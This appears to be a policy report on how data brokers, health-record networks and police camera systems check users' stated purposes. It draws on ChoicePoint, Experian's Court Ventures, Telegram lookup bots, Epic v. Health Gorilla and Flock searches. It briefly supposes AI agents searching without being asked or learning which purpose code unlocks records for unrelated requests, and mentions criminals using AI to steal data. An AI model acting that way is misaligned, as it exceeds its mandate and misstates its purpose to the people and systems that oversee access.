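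The two sides also disagree about what CLEAR contains. The letter, relying on press reports, lists utility records and geolocation data. The company says in its FAQ that CLEAR holds neither utility account information nor precise geolocation. The 2015 brochure advertised data from more than 70 utilities, so the groups' description may be partly out of date. But the groups also object to combining many ordinary records into one profile, and excluding certain data does not address that objection.

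Thomson Reuters has faced similar complaints before. MLex's *Plaintiffs seek final approval of Thomson Reuters' $27.5M privacy claims settlement* (2025) reports that plaintiffs asked a judge in January 2025 for final approval of a $27.5 million settlement of privacy claims over CLEAR. The BC General Employees' Union, a Canadian union that owns shares in the company, has asked it to commission an independent assessment of how police and immigration agencies use its products. LawSites' *Tell the Whole Truth, Thomson Reuters*, an editorial by critics of the company, says the union has pressed the issue since 2020. Thomson Reuters said in its April statement that consultants had helped with an assessment in 2025 and that it would publish key findings later in 2026.

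Both sides could accept narrower purposes without settling the argument about warrants. Thomson Reuters already bars customers from sharing jail data from Cook County, Illinois, with ICE or Customs and Border Protection. LexisNexis's extra question about parking and tolls shows that a menu can split "government agency" into narrower categories. States can also ask which federal agencies have received their drivers' details, because companies that resell motor vehicle data must show the motor vehicle department their records of recipients and purposes on request.

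## Access by false customers and stolen accounts

A purpose menu is useful only if the person choosing from it is the customer the seller approved. Criminals have got around this by opening accounts for nonexistent businesses and by taking over honest customers' accounts. A careful check at sign-up can stop a false business but not the later theft of a real customer's password.

### ChoicePoint's false businesses

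In the early 2000s ChoicePoint, a company near Atlanta, sold personal information to more than 50,000 businesses. Its files held names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, employment details and credit histories. It assured the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process". In 2005 it acknowledged that outsiders had obtained the financial records of more than 163,000 people.

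The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint accepted customers who lied about their credentials and gave rented mail drops as their business addresses. Some used fax machines in public shops to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. A small business may well send a fax from a copy shop, so one such application proves little. Several applications sent this way for different companies are more suspicious, but a reviewer has to compare them to notice the pattern.

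The credit reporting law requires companies to verify a new user's identity before providing a report. The FTC said ChoicePoint failed to do this and had no reasonable procedure for verifying what applicants meant to do with the reports. The fraud went back to 2001, about four years before the company announced it. Law enforcement agencies noticed the fraud first and sent ChoicePoint subpoenas that should have alerted the company. According to the FTC, ChoicePoint did not tighten its approvals or monitor its subscribers afterwards.

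ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting a violation, paying $10 million in civil penalties and $5 million to compensate consumers. The total was about $92 for each person exposed, slightly less than the $100 minimum that the victim of a wilful violation can claim in court. The FTC later counted at least 800 cases of identity theft, or one for every 200 people exposed. The true number is probably higher, because victims often never learn where a thief got their details.

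The settlement also required ChoicePoint to visit the premises of some applicants and to audit how subscribers used consumer reports. A visit would immediately reveal that an applicant's address was only a mail drop, but the subscriber audits also mattered because a visit would not show what a real business did with the reports. An independent professional had to audit the company's security every two years until 2026.

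In August 2018, Marquis Hooper, a Navy chief, opened an account with another restricted database by falsely claiming that his job required him to run background checks. Neither a visit nor an identity check would have stopped him, because he used his real identity and did work for the Navy. He then added his wife to the account. According to Military Times' *Former Navy chief sentenced in identity theft scam* (2023), the couple stole the personal information of more than 9,000 people and sold it on the dark web for $160,000, or about $18 a person. A call to Hooper's superiors would probably have exposed the lie.

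### The 2008 breach

In April 2008 ChoicePoint turned off an electronic tool that monitored access to one of its databases, and it did not notice for four months. During that time, an unknown person made unauthorised searches of the database, which included Social Security numbers, for 30 days. The searches exposed the personal information of 13,750 people.

This time the company found the breach itself and reported it to the FTC. The agency alleged that the tool would probably have revealed the searches much earlier, and that ChoicePoint had violated the 2006 order. In 2009 ChoicePoint, by then owned by LexisNexis's parent company, Reed Elsevier, agreed to pay $275,000, or $20 for each person exposed. It also had to report to the FTC every two months for two years on how it was protecting its databases.

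The false businesses had operated for about four years, while this intruder had access for a month with the main alarm off. Two cases can't establish a rule, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the false businesses searched through accounts ChoicePoint had approved, so no individual search looked unauthorised. To catch them, the company would have had to check whether a customer's searches made sense for its claimed business.

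### Court Ventures and Hieu Minh Ngo

Hieu Minh Ngo ran an identity theft service from his home in Vietnam. His customers paid to look up Americans' Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers. Krebs on Security (2014), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, used court documents to show that Ngo obtained much of this data by posing as a private investigator and becoming a paying customer of Court Ventures, a Californian company that sold court records.

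Court Ventures had an agreement with US Info Search, a data broker in Columbus, Ohio, that let each company's customers search the other's data. Once Court Ventures approved Ngo, he could also search US Info Search's database.

US Info Search said in a statement that Ngo had already applied to it directly and failed its normal vetting. It said only about 20% of business applicants pass. Dissent, the pseudonymous blogger who runs DataBreaches.net, reproduced the statement in *Pointing fingers, Thursday edition* (2014). If the company's account is right, its strict vetting did not keep Ngo from the data, because a partner with looser vetting gave him access.

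Experian, one of the three big credit bureaus, bought Court Ventures in March 2012. Ngo, an existing Court Ventures customer posing as a private investigator, went on searching for almost ten months after the purchase. He paid by wire transfer from a bank in Singapore, which might have raised questions about why he needed so much data on Americans. Experian says that Court Ventures had been selling to him for more than a year before the purchase, so he had access for about two years.

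Neither company noticed, but the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, did. According to US Info Search, Secret Service agents became suspicious of the payments from Singapore and made contact in December 2012. Tony Hadley, an Experian executive, later told a Senate committee that Experian had not had all the information it needed to vet the business before buying it. That may explain why Experian missed Ngo in March, but not why it missed him in the following months, when it owned the company and its customer files. Experian could have checked each inherited customer as if the customer were new.

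Law enforcement agents lured Ngo to the American territory of Guam with a fake business deal and arrested him there in 2013. He pleaded guilty the next year and received a 13-year sentence in July 2015 (Krebs on Security, 2015). Days later, Californian plaintiffs filed a class action accusing Experian of violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act and other laws. In 2022 an Experian subsidiary agreed to pay a group of states $1 million over the episode.

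### How much Ngo took

Reports of the case often mention 200 million Americans, the number covered by the database Ngo could search. But he had to pay for what he looked up.

| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| People whose records Ngo could reach | More than 200 million |
| Queries by his customers in the 18 months to February 2013 | About 3.1 million |
| Records those queries may have displayed, on Krebs's estimate | Up to 30 million |
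| People in whose names criminals then filed false tax returns | 13,673 |

Krebs's estimate is higher than the number of queries because each query usually returned several people. When he searched for himself on Ngo's site, he got several pages of results with at least ten records on each. A customer had to click and pay a little more to see a birth date or Social Security number, so the number of people whose most sensitive details Ngo sold lies between the figures in the table's last two rows. At the guilty plea, the prosecutor said the government did not yet know how many people the service had exposed.

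The false tax returns totaled $65 million, or nearly $4,800 for each victim. The Internal Revenue Service confirmed the count, which covers only one type of fraud. Prosecutors said that Ngo's customers also opened lines of credit in other people's names and ran up large debts.

### Who was responsible for Ngo's searches

Experian argued that nobody had accessed an Experian database. It said that the data belonged to US Info Search, that the sales began before the purchase, and that Experian stopped them as soon as it learned of the problem. It also objected, correctly, to any suggestion that Ngo had taken 200 million records. Krebs on Security (2014) went through Experian's points one by one, replying that it had never reported a breach of that size and asking why the database's owner mattered if Experian had profited from the sales.

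US Info Search blamed Experian, saying it had approved Ngo as a customer, collected possibly $500,000 or more from him, and kept the record of his searches on its own system. US Info Search believed that almost half of the queries came after Experian bought Court Ventures. It complained that Experian refused to hand over Ngo's application or search history. It also doubted that "breach" was the right word, because Court Ventures had given Ngo permission to use the system.

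Dissent was not persuaded, and asked whether a company could outsource its duty to protect people when the data came from its own database. A reader of the blog replied that US Info Search would have seen only Court Ventures as the requester unless each request Court Ventures passed on named the outside customer.

All the companies could defend themselves with statements that may well be true. US Info Search held the records but did not know who was asking for them. Experian held the customer's application, payments and search history, but could say that the records weren't its own. Only Experian could compare the customer with his searches, but it learned about him from the Secret Service.

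For consumer reports, the credit reporting law addresses this gap by requiring a reseller to name the end user to the original agency. But US Info Search advertises its data as falling outside that law. A seller of such data can ask its partners for their customers' names, but the law doesn't require the partners to provide them. US Info Search's agreement with another company limited the data to identity verification and fraud prevention, but this didn't restrain a customer whom one of the two companies had never met, and Ngo's customers used the data to commit fraud.

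Experian and the former owner of Court Ventures, Robert Gundling, also sued each other. Gundling wanted $2.3 million that Experian was holding back from the $16 million purchase price. Experian accused him of misleading it about Court Ventures, including that company's ties to Ngo's supposed investigation firm.

Hadley told the Senate committee in December 2013 that Experian knew who the victims were and would protect them, then added that there had been no allegation of harm. In March 2014, a prosecutor told the court that every Ngo customer the Secret Service had investigated admitted to buying the information purely for fraud. As far as US Info Search knew in April 2014, Experian had done nothing to notify the victims. The plaintiffs in the 2015 class action were still asking a court to order Experian to notify them.

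### Lookup bots

In 2023 a journalist typed a person's name and probable home state into a bot, an automated account, on the messaging app Telegram. The bot quickly returned a file listing every American address where that person had lived, back to a college dormitory. It also contained relatives' names and birth years, phone numbers, email addresses and a driving licence number. The file cost $15 in Bitcoin, and a Social Security number sometimes cost $20. 404 Media's *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America* reports that the data appeared to come from credit headers, and that sellers advertised the service in chat groups of criminals who rob, assault and shoot people. In some cases the sellers had got access by stealing the identities of former police officers.

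A bot like this removes most of the protection that a permissible-purpose rule gives a woman who has moved away from her stalker. He can buy her new address for $15 without inventing a court case or passing a credentialing check, because someone else has already gained access.

The best-documented case again involves US Info Search, which now writes its name USinfoSearch. Krebs on Security (2023) found that a Telegram bot had been selling background reports under the company's name for $8 to $40 since at least February 2023. The bot's operator had posted a report on Krebs as a sample. On 19 October, Krebs sent the sample to USinfoSearch and asked where it had come from.

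Scott Hostettler, the general manager of USinfoSearch's parent company, answered on 9 November. He suggested that thieves might be passing off other companies' data as USinfoSearch's, and said that its credentialing was tough "even for established honest companies". Twelve days later, after more questions, he acknowledged that the bot was using the account of a vetted client. He insisted that the company had not itself given the criminals access, which appears to be true. The client was a real business and the vetting had worked, but the check on who was using the client's account had been failing for about nine months when a journalist pointed it out.

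Hostettler also said that several times a month, fraudsters apply to his company posing as business owners or executives. They supply all the required documents, including licences that look like replicas of real ones, but he catches them by methods that don't rely on the documents. Within a week of a refusal, they apply again under the same identity. He has told the police and the people whose names the fraudsters used, but neither is keen to act when nobody has caught the culprit. By this account the sign-up check works fairly well, though Hostettler can count only the frauds he has detected.

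The bot's operator claimed to handle about 100 lookups a day through Telegram and about 400 through an API. If he wasn't exaggerating to attract customers, the bot handled more than 180,000 lookups a year, and programs sent four-fifths of them. He also claimed to be using stolen credentials for USinfoSearch's own API. USinfoSearch did not tell Krebs whether customers needed a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, to log in.

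404 Media's *Feds Charge Alleged 'TLO' Underground Data Broker* reports that federal prosecutors charged Chouby Charleron of Baltimore, who allegedly sold the personal information of more than 5,000 people, including Social Security numbers. According to the charges, co-conspirators used the data for credit card fraud. Such sellers often call their services "TLO", after TransUnion's TLOxp database, whether or not the data comes from it.

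### TransUnion's answer

TransUnion told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that it protects TLOxp with "rigorous credentialing of all users", strict access controls and ongoing monitoring. It said that in the rare cases where it finds that a customer has misused the data, it closes the account and works with the police. It repeated to 404 Media that confirmed misuse is very rare, and that fraudsters sometimes pull data from elsewhere and label it TLOxp.

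404 Media warned that many advertisements for TLOxp access could be scams. It found nearly 50 such advertisements on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, where some sellers offered Social Security numbers for as little as $30. Fiverr removed the listings after 404 Media asked about them. Professionals who pay for lawful access have an interest in spotting people who abuse it. Valerie McGilvrey, who traces vehicles for repossession, said that earlier advertisements had begun to disappear after private investigators reported the accounts to the database companies.

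TransUnion's claim that misuse is rare has the same weakness as Thomson Reuters' count of its investigations into CLEAR users. TransUnion can count only the misuse it confirms, and a search with a stolen login looks like any other in the log. USinfoSearch also first suggested that the criminals had mislabelled somebody else's data, and later had to retract that. TransUnion may still be right, but USinfoSearch's mistake shows that a company can sincerely give this explanation before it has checked.

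If a bot has posted a sample report on a named person, the seller can check its log for a search for that person at about the right time. A match would identify the account. USinfoSearch had a lead of this kind from Krebs's own report and took about a month to confirm where the data had come from.

### Stolen logins and licences in 2026

In September 2026, criminals used one police officer's login to get into Florida's driver records. Greig (2026), in *Florida says motor vehicle data breach tied to credentials stolen*, reports that the officer, who worked in Plant City, had improperly kept the login on a personal device. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and, as proof, published what it said was Jeffrey Epstein's driver record.

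The hackers claimed to have taken 200,000 records from the state's Driver and Vehicle Information Database, according to Hasenberg (2026), in *FLHSMV data breached, hackers claim 200,000 driver records compromised*. That would be about five records for every resident of the officer's town, and anyone monitoring each account's downloads should have noticed long before the total got that high. The state's motor vehicle department learned of the breach on 4 September and confirmed it publicly six days later, but made a formal announcement only in mid-October, as Creative Loafing Tampa's *Florida announces massive data breach weeks after 'malicious actor' accessed DMV* (2026) reported.

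The officer had a permissible purpose as a government user, and the state was right to give him access, but anyone with his login could get the same access.

Criminals can also steal the documents that sellers use to verify new customers. On 31 August 2026 a source told Krebs about a new dark web service that claimed to sell scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*). The service offered Krebs's own Virginia licence as a free sample. With permission from friends and relatives, he searched for their licences and found nine. Each owner had been travelling on or close to the date attached to the images. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and one had shown his licence at a cannabis shop whose owner used IDScan, a Louisiana identity verification company.

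IDScan has since confirmed a breach, and the FBI has opened an inquiry. The sellers claimed they had been copying new data for over a year. In the 24 hours Krebs watched, the number of licences on offer grew by nearly 400,000. Some records included images of both sides of the card in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light.

In 2023, Hostettler worried about forged licences that looked real. A fraudster can now buy a scan of a real licence, so a seller who asks applicants to upload one learns only that the applicant has the image. Calling a business on a number the seller found itself, or visiting its premises, would still catch many impostors, but both cost more than accepting a file. Businesses outsourced licence checks to a specialist, which created a single collection for criminals to steal from.

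AI is also shortening the time between stealing a login and using it. Greig reports that, according to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used AI to search for credentials, navigate unfamiliar systems and steal data. In one case, an intruder used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Florida has blamed its breach only on the officer's stolen login.

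### Checking the sender of each query

At least one company has had some success checking requests as they arrive. Police can ask phone and internet companies for customer data without a subpoena if they attest that someone's life is in danger. These emergency requests work much like a certification, and criminals file false ones from hacked police email accounts. Many companies now route the requests through Kodex, a firm that checks the police force's reputation and other details about the sender.

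In August 2023 the operator of the USinfoSearch bot advertised a working Kodex account for sale. Matt Donahue, a co-founder of Kodex, told Krebs that his company had recognised the account as false from the beginning, because its genuine email address belonged to a police officer in India but the person who set it up was connecting from Brazil. Kodex let him in as a trap and passed on none of his requests. Companies that use Kodex can also see whether the same officer or police force has approached other companies. Donahue was describing his own product, and he could only report the impostors it had caught.

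AI agents would remove some of these clues. Many agents run on a cloud provider's servers, so a lawful request from an investigator in Ohio may arrive from a data centre in another state or country. A seller that treated every such connection as suspicious would block honest customers, but accepting them all would mean losing the clue that gave away the man in Brazil. Unusual speed and searches in the middle of the night have also been signs of a hijacked account, but both are normal for an agent.

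An agent also needs a login to search a restricted database. If the investigator in the earlier example gives his agent his own password, he puts it in one more place where somebody could steal it, as the Florida officer did with his personal device. A thief could then look up the woman's address, and the seller's log would show a licensed investigator who selected "litigation". The log would show the same thing if the investigator had searched himself or if his agent had searched without being asked, so nobody reading it could tell which of the three had happened.

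An agent's developer might hold the account with the data seller and run searches for thousands of its own users. The seller would then know the developer about as well as US Info Search knew Court Ventures, and would know nothing about the users. Even if it vetted the developer strictly, it could still supply data to someone it had already refused as a customer. To prevent this, the seller would need the user's identity with every search and a way to check that the developer had not made it up.

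## Purpose codes in the exchange of medical records

American hospitals and clinics already use software that states a purpose each time it requests personal data from another organisation's software. When a patient visits a new clinic, the clinic's software can request her records from her earlier doctors' systems, with a code that means "treatment". By August 2026, organisations had shared 1.5 billion documents through one national network alone, according to The Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026). An AI agent that had to declare a purpose each time it looked somebody up would make requests in much the same way.

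A false purpose code can expose more than a false choice on a data broker's menu, because a medical record usually contains the patient's diagnoses as well as her address. A stalker who could pass for a clinic might use the record to find the woman in the earlier example.

### How the networks work

Two national frameworks cover this exchange, Carequality and the newer, federally backed Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which went live in December 2023. Each hospital holds its own records, with no central store, and the frameworks supply common rules and a directory of the organisations that may send requests.

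TEFCA admits members through several layers, according to the May 2026 edition of The Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, makes the policy and has put The Sequoia Project, a non-profit, in charge of oversight. Below them, approved networks connect directly to one another and sign up members such as hospitals, clinics and software companies, which may connect further organisations. Carequality also relies on companies that connect customers and are supposed to vet them. Health Gorilla, which gathers patients' records from providers, laboratories and pharmacies, does this in both frameworks.

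A hospital may therefore receive a request from a clinic it has never dealt with, which joined through a network the hospital has never dealt with either. This resembles the resale chain that gave Ngo access to US Info Search's data, except that each request includes the requesting organisation's name and purpose.

TEFCA also provides for companies that send requests on behalf of another organisation, which it calls the principal. The principal has to pass the vetting even if another company's software sends its requests.

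### What a treatment code unlocks

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a provider share a patient's record with another provider for treatment without the patient's permission. It also exempts these disclosures from its usual rule that record holders release only the minimum necessary information. A request coded for treatment can therefore return much of a patient's history, whereas a landlord would need only a "match" or "no match" answer.

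TEFCA has two treatment codes, which differ mainly in whether the record holder has to answer.

| | Optional code (T-TREAT) | Required code (T-TRTMNT) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | Health care providers and companies acting for them | Providers that have passed vetting, and companies acting for them |
| Must another provider answer? | It should, but it may decline | Yes |
| Fee for answering | None | None |

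Providers automatically answer requests that carry the required code because the rules oblige them to and because a refusal could leave a doctor without a patient's allergies or test results. Federal law also penalises "information blocking", which roughly means withholding electronic records without a good reason. Staff could not review the requests anyway, because organisations exchanged 415 million documents through TEFCA in the first three months of 2026, or more than 50 every second.

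The answering hospital's software can check that the directory lists the sender as eligible to use the code. It can't check whether the patient has an appointment with the sender, so the system depends heavily on whoever admitted the sender. ONC's *What Makes TEFCA Different* explains that TEFCA added vetting for the required code because record holders must answer requests that use it. The vetting began in late 2024. The network that sponsors an applicant collects the evidence, and the other networks can object.

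### What the lawsuit alleges

On 13 January 2026 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health record software, sued Health Gorilla and several of its clients in a federal court in California. The health care organisations OCHIN, Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health Care were co-plaintiffs. The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists claims of fraud, aiding and abetting fraud, breach of contract, and violations of computer crime and unfair competition laws. Fierce Healthcare's *Health Gorilla urges court to toss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* notes that the suit does not name TEFCA or Carequality as defendants.

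The plaintiffs allege that the clients took nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to need them for treatment, and then marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the complaint describes "organized syndicates" that hid behind shell companies, fictitious websites and fake National Provider Identifiers, the numbers that identify American health care providers. The complaint alleges that when somebody caught one of these companies, the people behind it set up another.

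The most detailed allegations concern RavillaMed, which offers care for people with chronic illnesses. The plaintiffs say that it took more than 17,000 records from organisations using Epic's software in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending far fewer back. They argue that a company really treating patients would create records of its own for other providers to request. They also point to its website, which allegedly had stock photographs and lacked important contact details.

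This doesn't prove that RavillaMed treated nobody, since a small company that reviews other doctors' notes and telephones patients might honestly read many more records than it writes. But a network can measure that imbalance without knowing the company's intentions, and 17,000 records in a month would stand out in a small company's account even though they are a tiny share of TEFCA's total. The complaint also alleges that the defendants added clinically useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients. If that is true, a check that only counted documents would have missed the defendants.

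The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla let these companies in and failed to stop them. They say it was responsible for vetting its clients and making sure they used the frameworks to treat patients.

### Health Gorilla's answer

Health Gorilla denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Bob Watson, said in January that the company had suspended the connections in question and begun an investigation as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns. In February the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the lawsuit relied on facts it had volunteered to help Epic investigate, and that Epic had turned a dispute about the networks' governance into a federal case and a "smear campaign". Keeler (2026) reports in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that RavillaMed and another defendant, LlamaLab, filed their own motion to dismiss.

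Health Gorilla also argued that it had a "lack of actual knowledge" of any wrongdoing, according to an Epic spokesperson quoted in MedCity News (2026). Epic replied that Health Gorilla had a responsibility to know why its clients were taking the data. Health Gorilla's argument may work against the claim of aiding and abetting, since California law generally requires actual knowledge of the fraud. It would help much less against a claim that Health Gorilla broke a contract to vet its clients. A test of actual knowledge also leaves a gatekeeper less exposed to liability if it asks fewer questions. The credit reporting law avoids this problem for most purposes by requiring a seller to have a reason to believe that the buyer's purpose is genuine.

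Health Gorilla says Epic's suit is meant to deter competitors and customers from new ways of sharing data. The startup Particle Health had already sued Epic in 2024 over similar complaints. In September 2025 a judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims but let three federal antitrust claims continue, Healthcare Dive reports. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*) that in the same ruling the judge had called Carequality's corrective action plan for Particle "entirely reasonable". Epic may well benefit when its rivals lose access, but that doesn't establish whether anyone misused the records.

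### GuardDog's admission

One defendant has admitted part of what the plaintiffs allege. In March 2026 GuardDog Telehealth, a client of Health Gorilla, agreed to a judgment in which it said that it had planned to manage chronic illnesses and monitor patients remotely, but that this "did not happen". Instead, for as long as it existed, it had requested and summarised medical records and given them to law firms. Its predecessor, Critical Care Nurse Consulting, had done the same from 2022 to 2024. According to Epic (2026), the court entered the judgment on 2 April and permanently barred GuardDog from TEFCA and Carequality. The judgment also requires GuardDog to delete the patient information it obtained through them.

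The admission is weaker evidence against Health Gorilla. GuardDog said it had thought its requests were allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about its business. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about any use other than treatment. Days later the two companies jointly released a 2025 marketing case study that presented GuardDog's services as treatment. Health Gorilla said GuardDog had described its services the same way in 21 recorded meetings.

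GuardDog's co-owner, Justine Hanna, said in the joint release that the services had been for treatment and that the patients had signed HIPAA authorisations. According to the judgment, though, the planned care did not happen. The authorisations, if they were valid, suggest that some patients were content for their lawyers to see the records. But a patient's consent to send records to a law firm doesn't make the request one for treatment. If the request had been labelled accurately, the hospital could have checked the consent form before deciding whether to answer.

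Requests with the treatment code reliably produced records, and GuardDog says it believed the code was the right one. Even if everyone at the company acted in good faith, its account shows a risk with AI agents. An agent that has learned which code gets records could easily use it for requests that have nothing to do with treatment.

### Records taken in SelfRx's name

Epic alleged that SelfRx, which managed chronic conditions and went out of business in 2025, took more than 100,000 records, over a third of the total in the lawsuit. In June 2026 SelfRx's founder, Martin Hensel, swore that the company had asked for the records of only 21 patients and received fewer than 100 records, covering 15 of them. "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records," he wrote. The plaintiffs then dropped their claims against SelfRx, according to Healthcare Dive.

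Hensel said SelfRx had worked with Unit 387, an intermediary that is also a defendant, to get records through Carequality. He said SelfRx never gave Unit 387 or Health Gorilla permission to make requests on its behalf, and that nobody had SelfRx sign the contract that was supposed to govern its connection. GuardDog has said Unit 387 posed as Critical Care Nurse Consulting to request records without GuardDog's knowledge. Healthcare Dive could not reach Unit 387 for comment, and no court has decided whether either account is true.

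Epic still maintains that somebody took the records through SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. If both Epic and Hensel are right, hospitals answered requests in SelfRx's name more than 100,000 times, although SelfRx itself had asked for only 21 patients' records. Each request would have had an apparently valid sender and an accepted purpose code. The hospitals had no signed statement from SelfRx that they could check, and SelfRx apparently had no way to notice what others were doing in its name. SelfRx would probably have discovered the problem quickly if it had received an alert whenever daily requests in its name passed a limit it had set.

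The Sequoia Project has updated its summary of the case since the plaintiffs dropped SelfRx. The summary lists the case as pending and includes the injunction against GuardDog, but no decision on the motions to dismiss.

### What TEFCA has changed

New rules for the required treatment code took effect on 3 August 2026. The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026) requires an applicant's network to submit the applicant's provider number, any website, and evidence that HIPAA covers the applicant. The best evidence is a document showing that the applicant took part in a standard electronic insurance or pharmacy transaction within the past 90 days. Until the end of 2026, a listing in a federal Medicare directory is also accepted. The old process accepted a wider range of documents, such as a malpractice insurance certificate or a state licence listing.

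A company with no patients should struggle to produce a recent insurance claim, which is harder to fake than a website. But the rules also accept an eligibility inquiry, in which a provider asks an insurer whether someone is covered. An inquiry shows that the applicant can use the billing system, but not that it has treated anyone.

An applicant whose requests don't come from an ordinary electronic health record system must also describe what triggers them. This requirement suits AI agents well because a reviewer can compare a specific trigger, such as "when a patient books an appointment", with the applicant's later requests. A trigger such as "when the agent decides it needs more information" would be almost useless for that comparison.

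The vetting deliberately does not cover how applicants later use the records. Under the rules, neither an applicant's secondary use of the records nor the fact that it provides only limited treatment will typically support an objection. Hospitals reuse records for billing and other lawful purposes, so a ban on all secondary use would exclude them. But a company that treated a few patients and sent thousands of other people's records to law firms might also pass the vetting, though it would violate the rules each time it falsely used the code.

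The Sequoia Project presented a draft of the accompanying treatment rules in May. The draft would allow the required code only for a documented clinical event that has happened or is planned, such as a booked appointment, a referral or a prescription to fill. An auditor could look for these documents. However, the draft also lists a note that the provider reviewed the records it obtained and acted on them, which a sham provider could write after taking the records.

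Other measures target companies that return under new names. In February, The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Treatment Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) proposed that networks find out who owns 5% or more of each member, whether the member had belonged to TEFCA before, and why it left. A May draft, The Sequoia Project's *Restricted Participation List* (2026), would have networks report members they suspend or remove for specified reasons within one business day, so that every network could consult a shared list. The two proposals depend on each other, because a list of companies won't show that a banned company's owner has formed a new one. But the August vetting rules don't require the sponsoring network to show the others who owns a company.

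Since 4 June The Sequoia Project has also had a published range of penalties for networks that fail to make their members follow the rules, including written warnings, a ban on adding members and expulsion. Later that month HHS, the federal health department, announced a new oversight contract and further reviews of networks and their members. ONC said it would refer suspected fraud to investigators, including the Justice Department. All these rules belong to TEFCA, so they don't bind Carequality, through which somebody allegedly took the records in SelfRx's name.

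### What stricter checks cost honest providers

Health Gorilla argues that Epic is restricting the flow of health data in ways that could make care less safe. Tyler Giesting, a consultant at West Monroe who is not a party to the case, told TechTarget that the litigation could have a chilling effect while organisations work out how it affects them. Neither has published evidence that a patient has been harmed. Even before the lawsuit, the vetting excluded some genuine providers. The Sequoia Project acknowledged in February that certain providers covered by HIPAA could not use the required code, so the August rules widened eligibility while tightening the evidence requirements.

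New applicants face the clearest delays. Other networks have at least five business days to object to an applicant with a recent transaction, and at least 40 to object to one that relies on a Medicare listing. If a network objects, the applicant waits while its sponsor tries to settle the matter or takes it to a vote of the networks. Only a unanimous vote can admit or reject the applicant. Otherwise the sponsor can ask ONC, which has 15 business days to decide but can extend that deadline as often as it likes.

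This process also gives competitors some power over one another. A network that objects may vote on its own objection, and a single vote can prevent unanimous approval. Epic runs one of the networks, so Health Gorilla's complaint about Epic's motives is somewhat relevant. The rules limit abuse by requiring an objector to name the part of the definition that the applicant fails to meet and to support any challenge to the applicant's evidence. ONC can also overrule an unfounded objection.

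Established hospitals avoid most of this burden because they are vetted once, and their doctors can then send requests without waiting. A new clinic can use the optional code in the meantime, but it may not get an answer. The burden is heaviest on providers who never bill electronically, such as a doctor who accepts only cash. HIPAA generally doesn't cover them, so they can't use the required code.

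Checking individual requests need not slow care if software does the checking. A clinic's system already records the appointment that prompted a request and could attach a reference to it, much as an AI agent might attach a signed statement of its purpose. A sham clinic could invent appointments, so someone outside the clinic would have to confirm some of them.

Patients could help detect false claims of treatment. HIPAA gives a patient the right to ask a provider for a list of those to whom it has disclosed her records, but the provider may leave out disclosures for treatment. A company that falsely claims to treat her can therefore stay off the list. Automatically notifying the patient of each request would not delay doctors, and a patient who had never heard of the clinic making the request could report it the same day.

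## The reason field in police licence plate searches

Flock Safety, which runs a national network of roadside cameras, asks police officers for a reason each time they search it. American police forces have to release many of their records to anyone who requests them, including logs of these searches, and campaigners and journalists have read millions of the reasons officers entered. Data sellers and hospital networks rarely let outsiders see the purposes their users enter.

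### How a search works

Flock's cameras photograph every passing car and record its licence plate, make, model and colour, along with the time and place. In August 2026 the company had more than 120,000 cameras, which recorded 20 billion plate scans a month, according to a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

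An officer types in a plate, chooses how far back to look, and gives a reason. He doesn't need a warrant. He can search his own force's cameras and any that other forces share with it. Flock Safety also offers a National Lookup, which searches for a complete plate number across every force that has opted in. The results list where and when cameras recorded the car. For the woman in the earlier example, a few weeks of results would probably reveal her new neighbourhood and her workplace.

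Until December 2025, officers typed the reason for a search as free text. Flock's contracts allow only "bona fide investigations" of crime, but the software had no list of permissible purposes and did not check the reason against that limit.

Each search appears in the logs of the officer's own force and of every force whose cameras it covered. The American Civil Liberties Union reports that 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally. A small town's log can therefore contain searches by thousands of distant forces, and a campaigner who obtains the log can read them all.

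### What officers typed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests to obtain data on more than 12 million licence plate searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF looked for "protest" and related terms in the reason field, and matched the entries to the dates and places of demonstrations.

More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches. Nineteen agencies logged dozens of searches that corresponded to the "No Kings" marches of June and October 2025. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 searches related to various protests. Police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, giving the reason "ATL No Kings Protest" (ATL means "attempt to locate").

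These hundreds of searches were fewer than one in 10,000 of the 12 million, and some had an obvious justification. For example, an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody meant to cause harm at protests. In most cases, though, the officers named no crime.

In May 2026 EFF reported more ordinary uses, with little connection to the serious crimes police usually cite when they buy the cameras. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks. Several forces entered "employment" or something similar as the reason, apparently while checking job applicants. EFF also found that 26 agencies had run searches because of noise complaints, such as loud music or exhausts.

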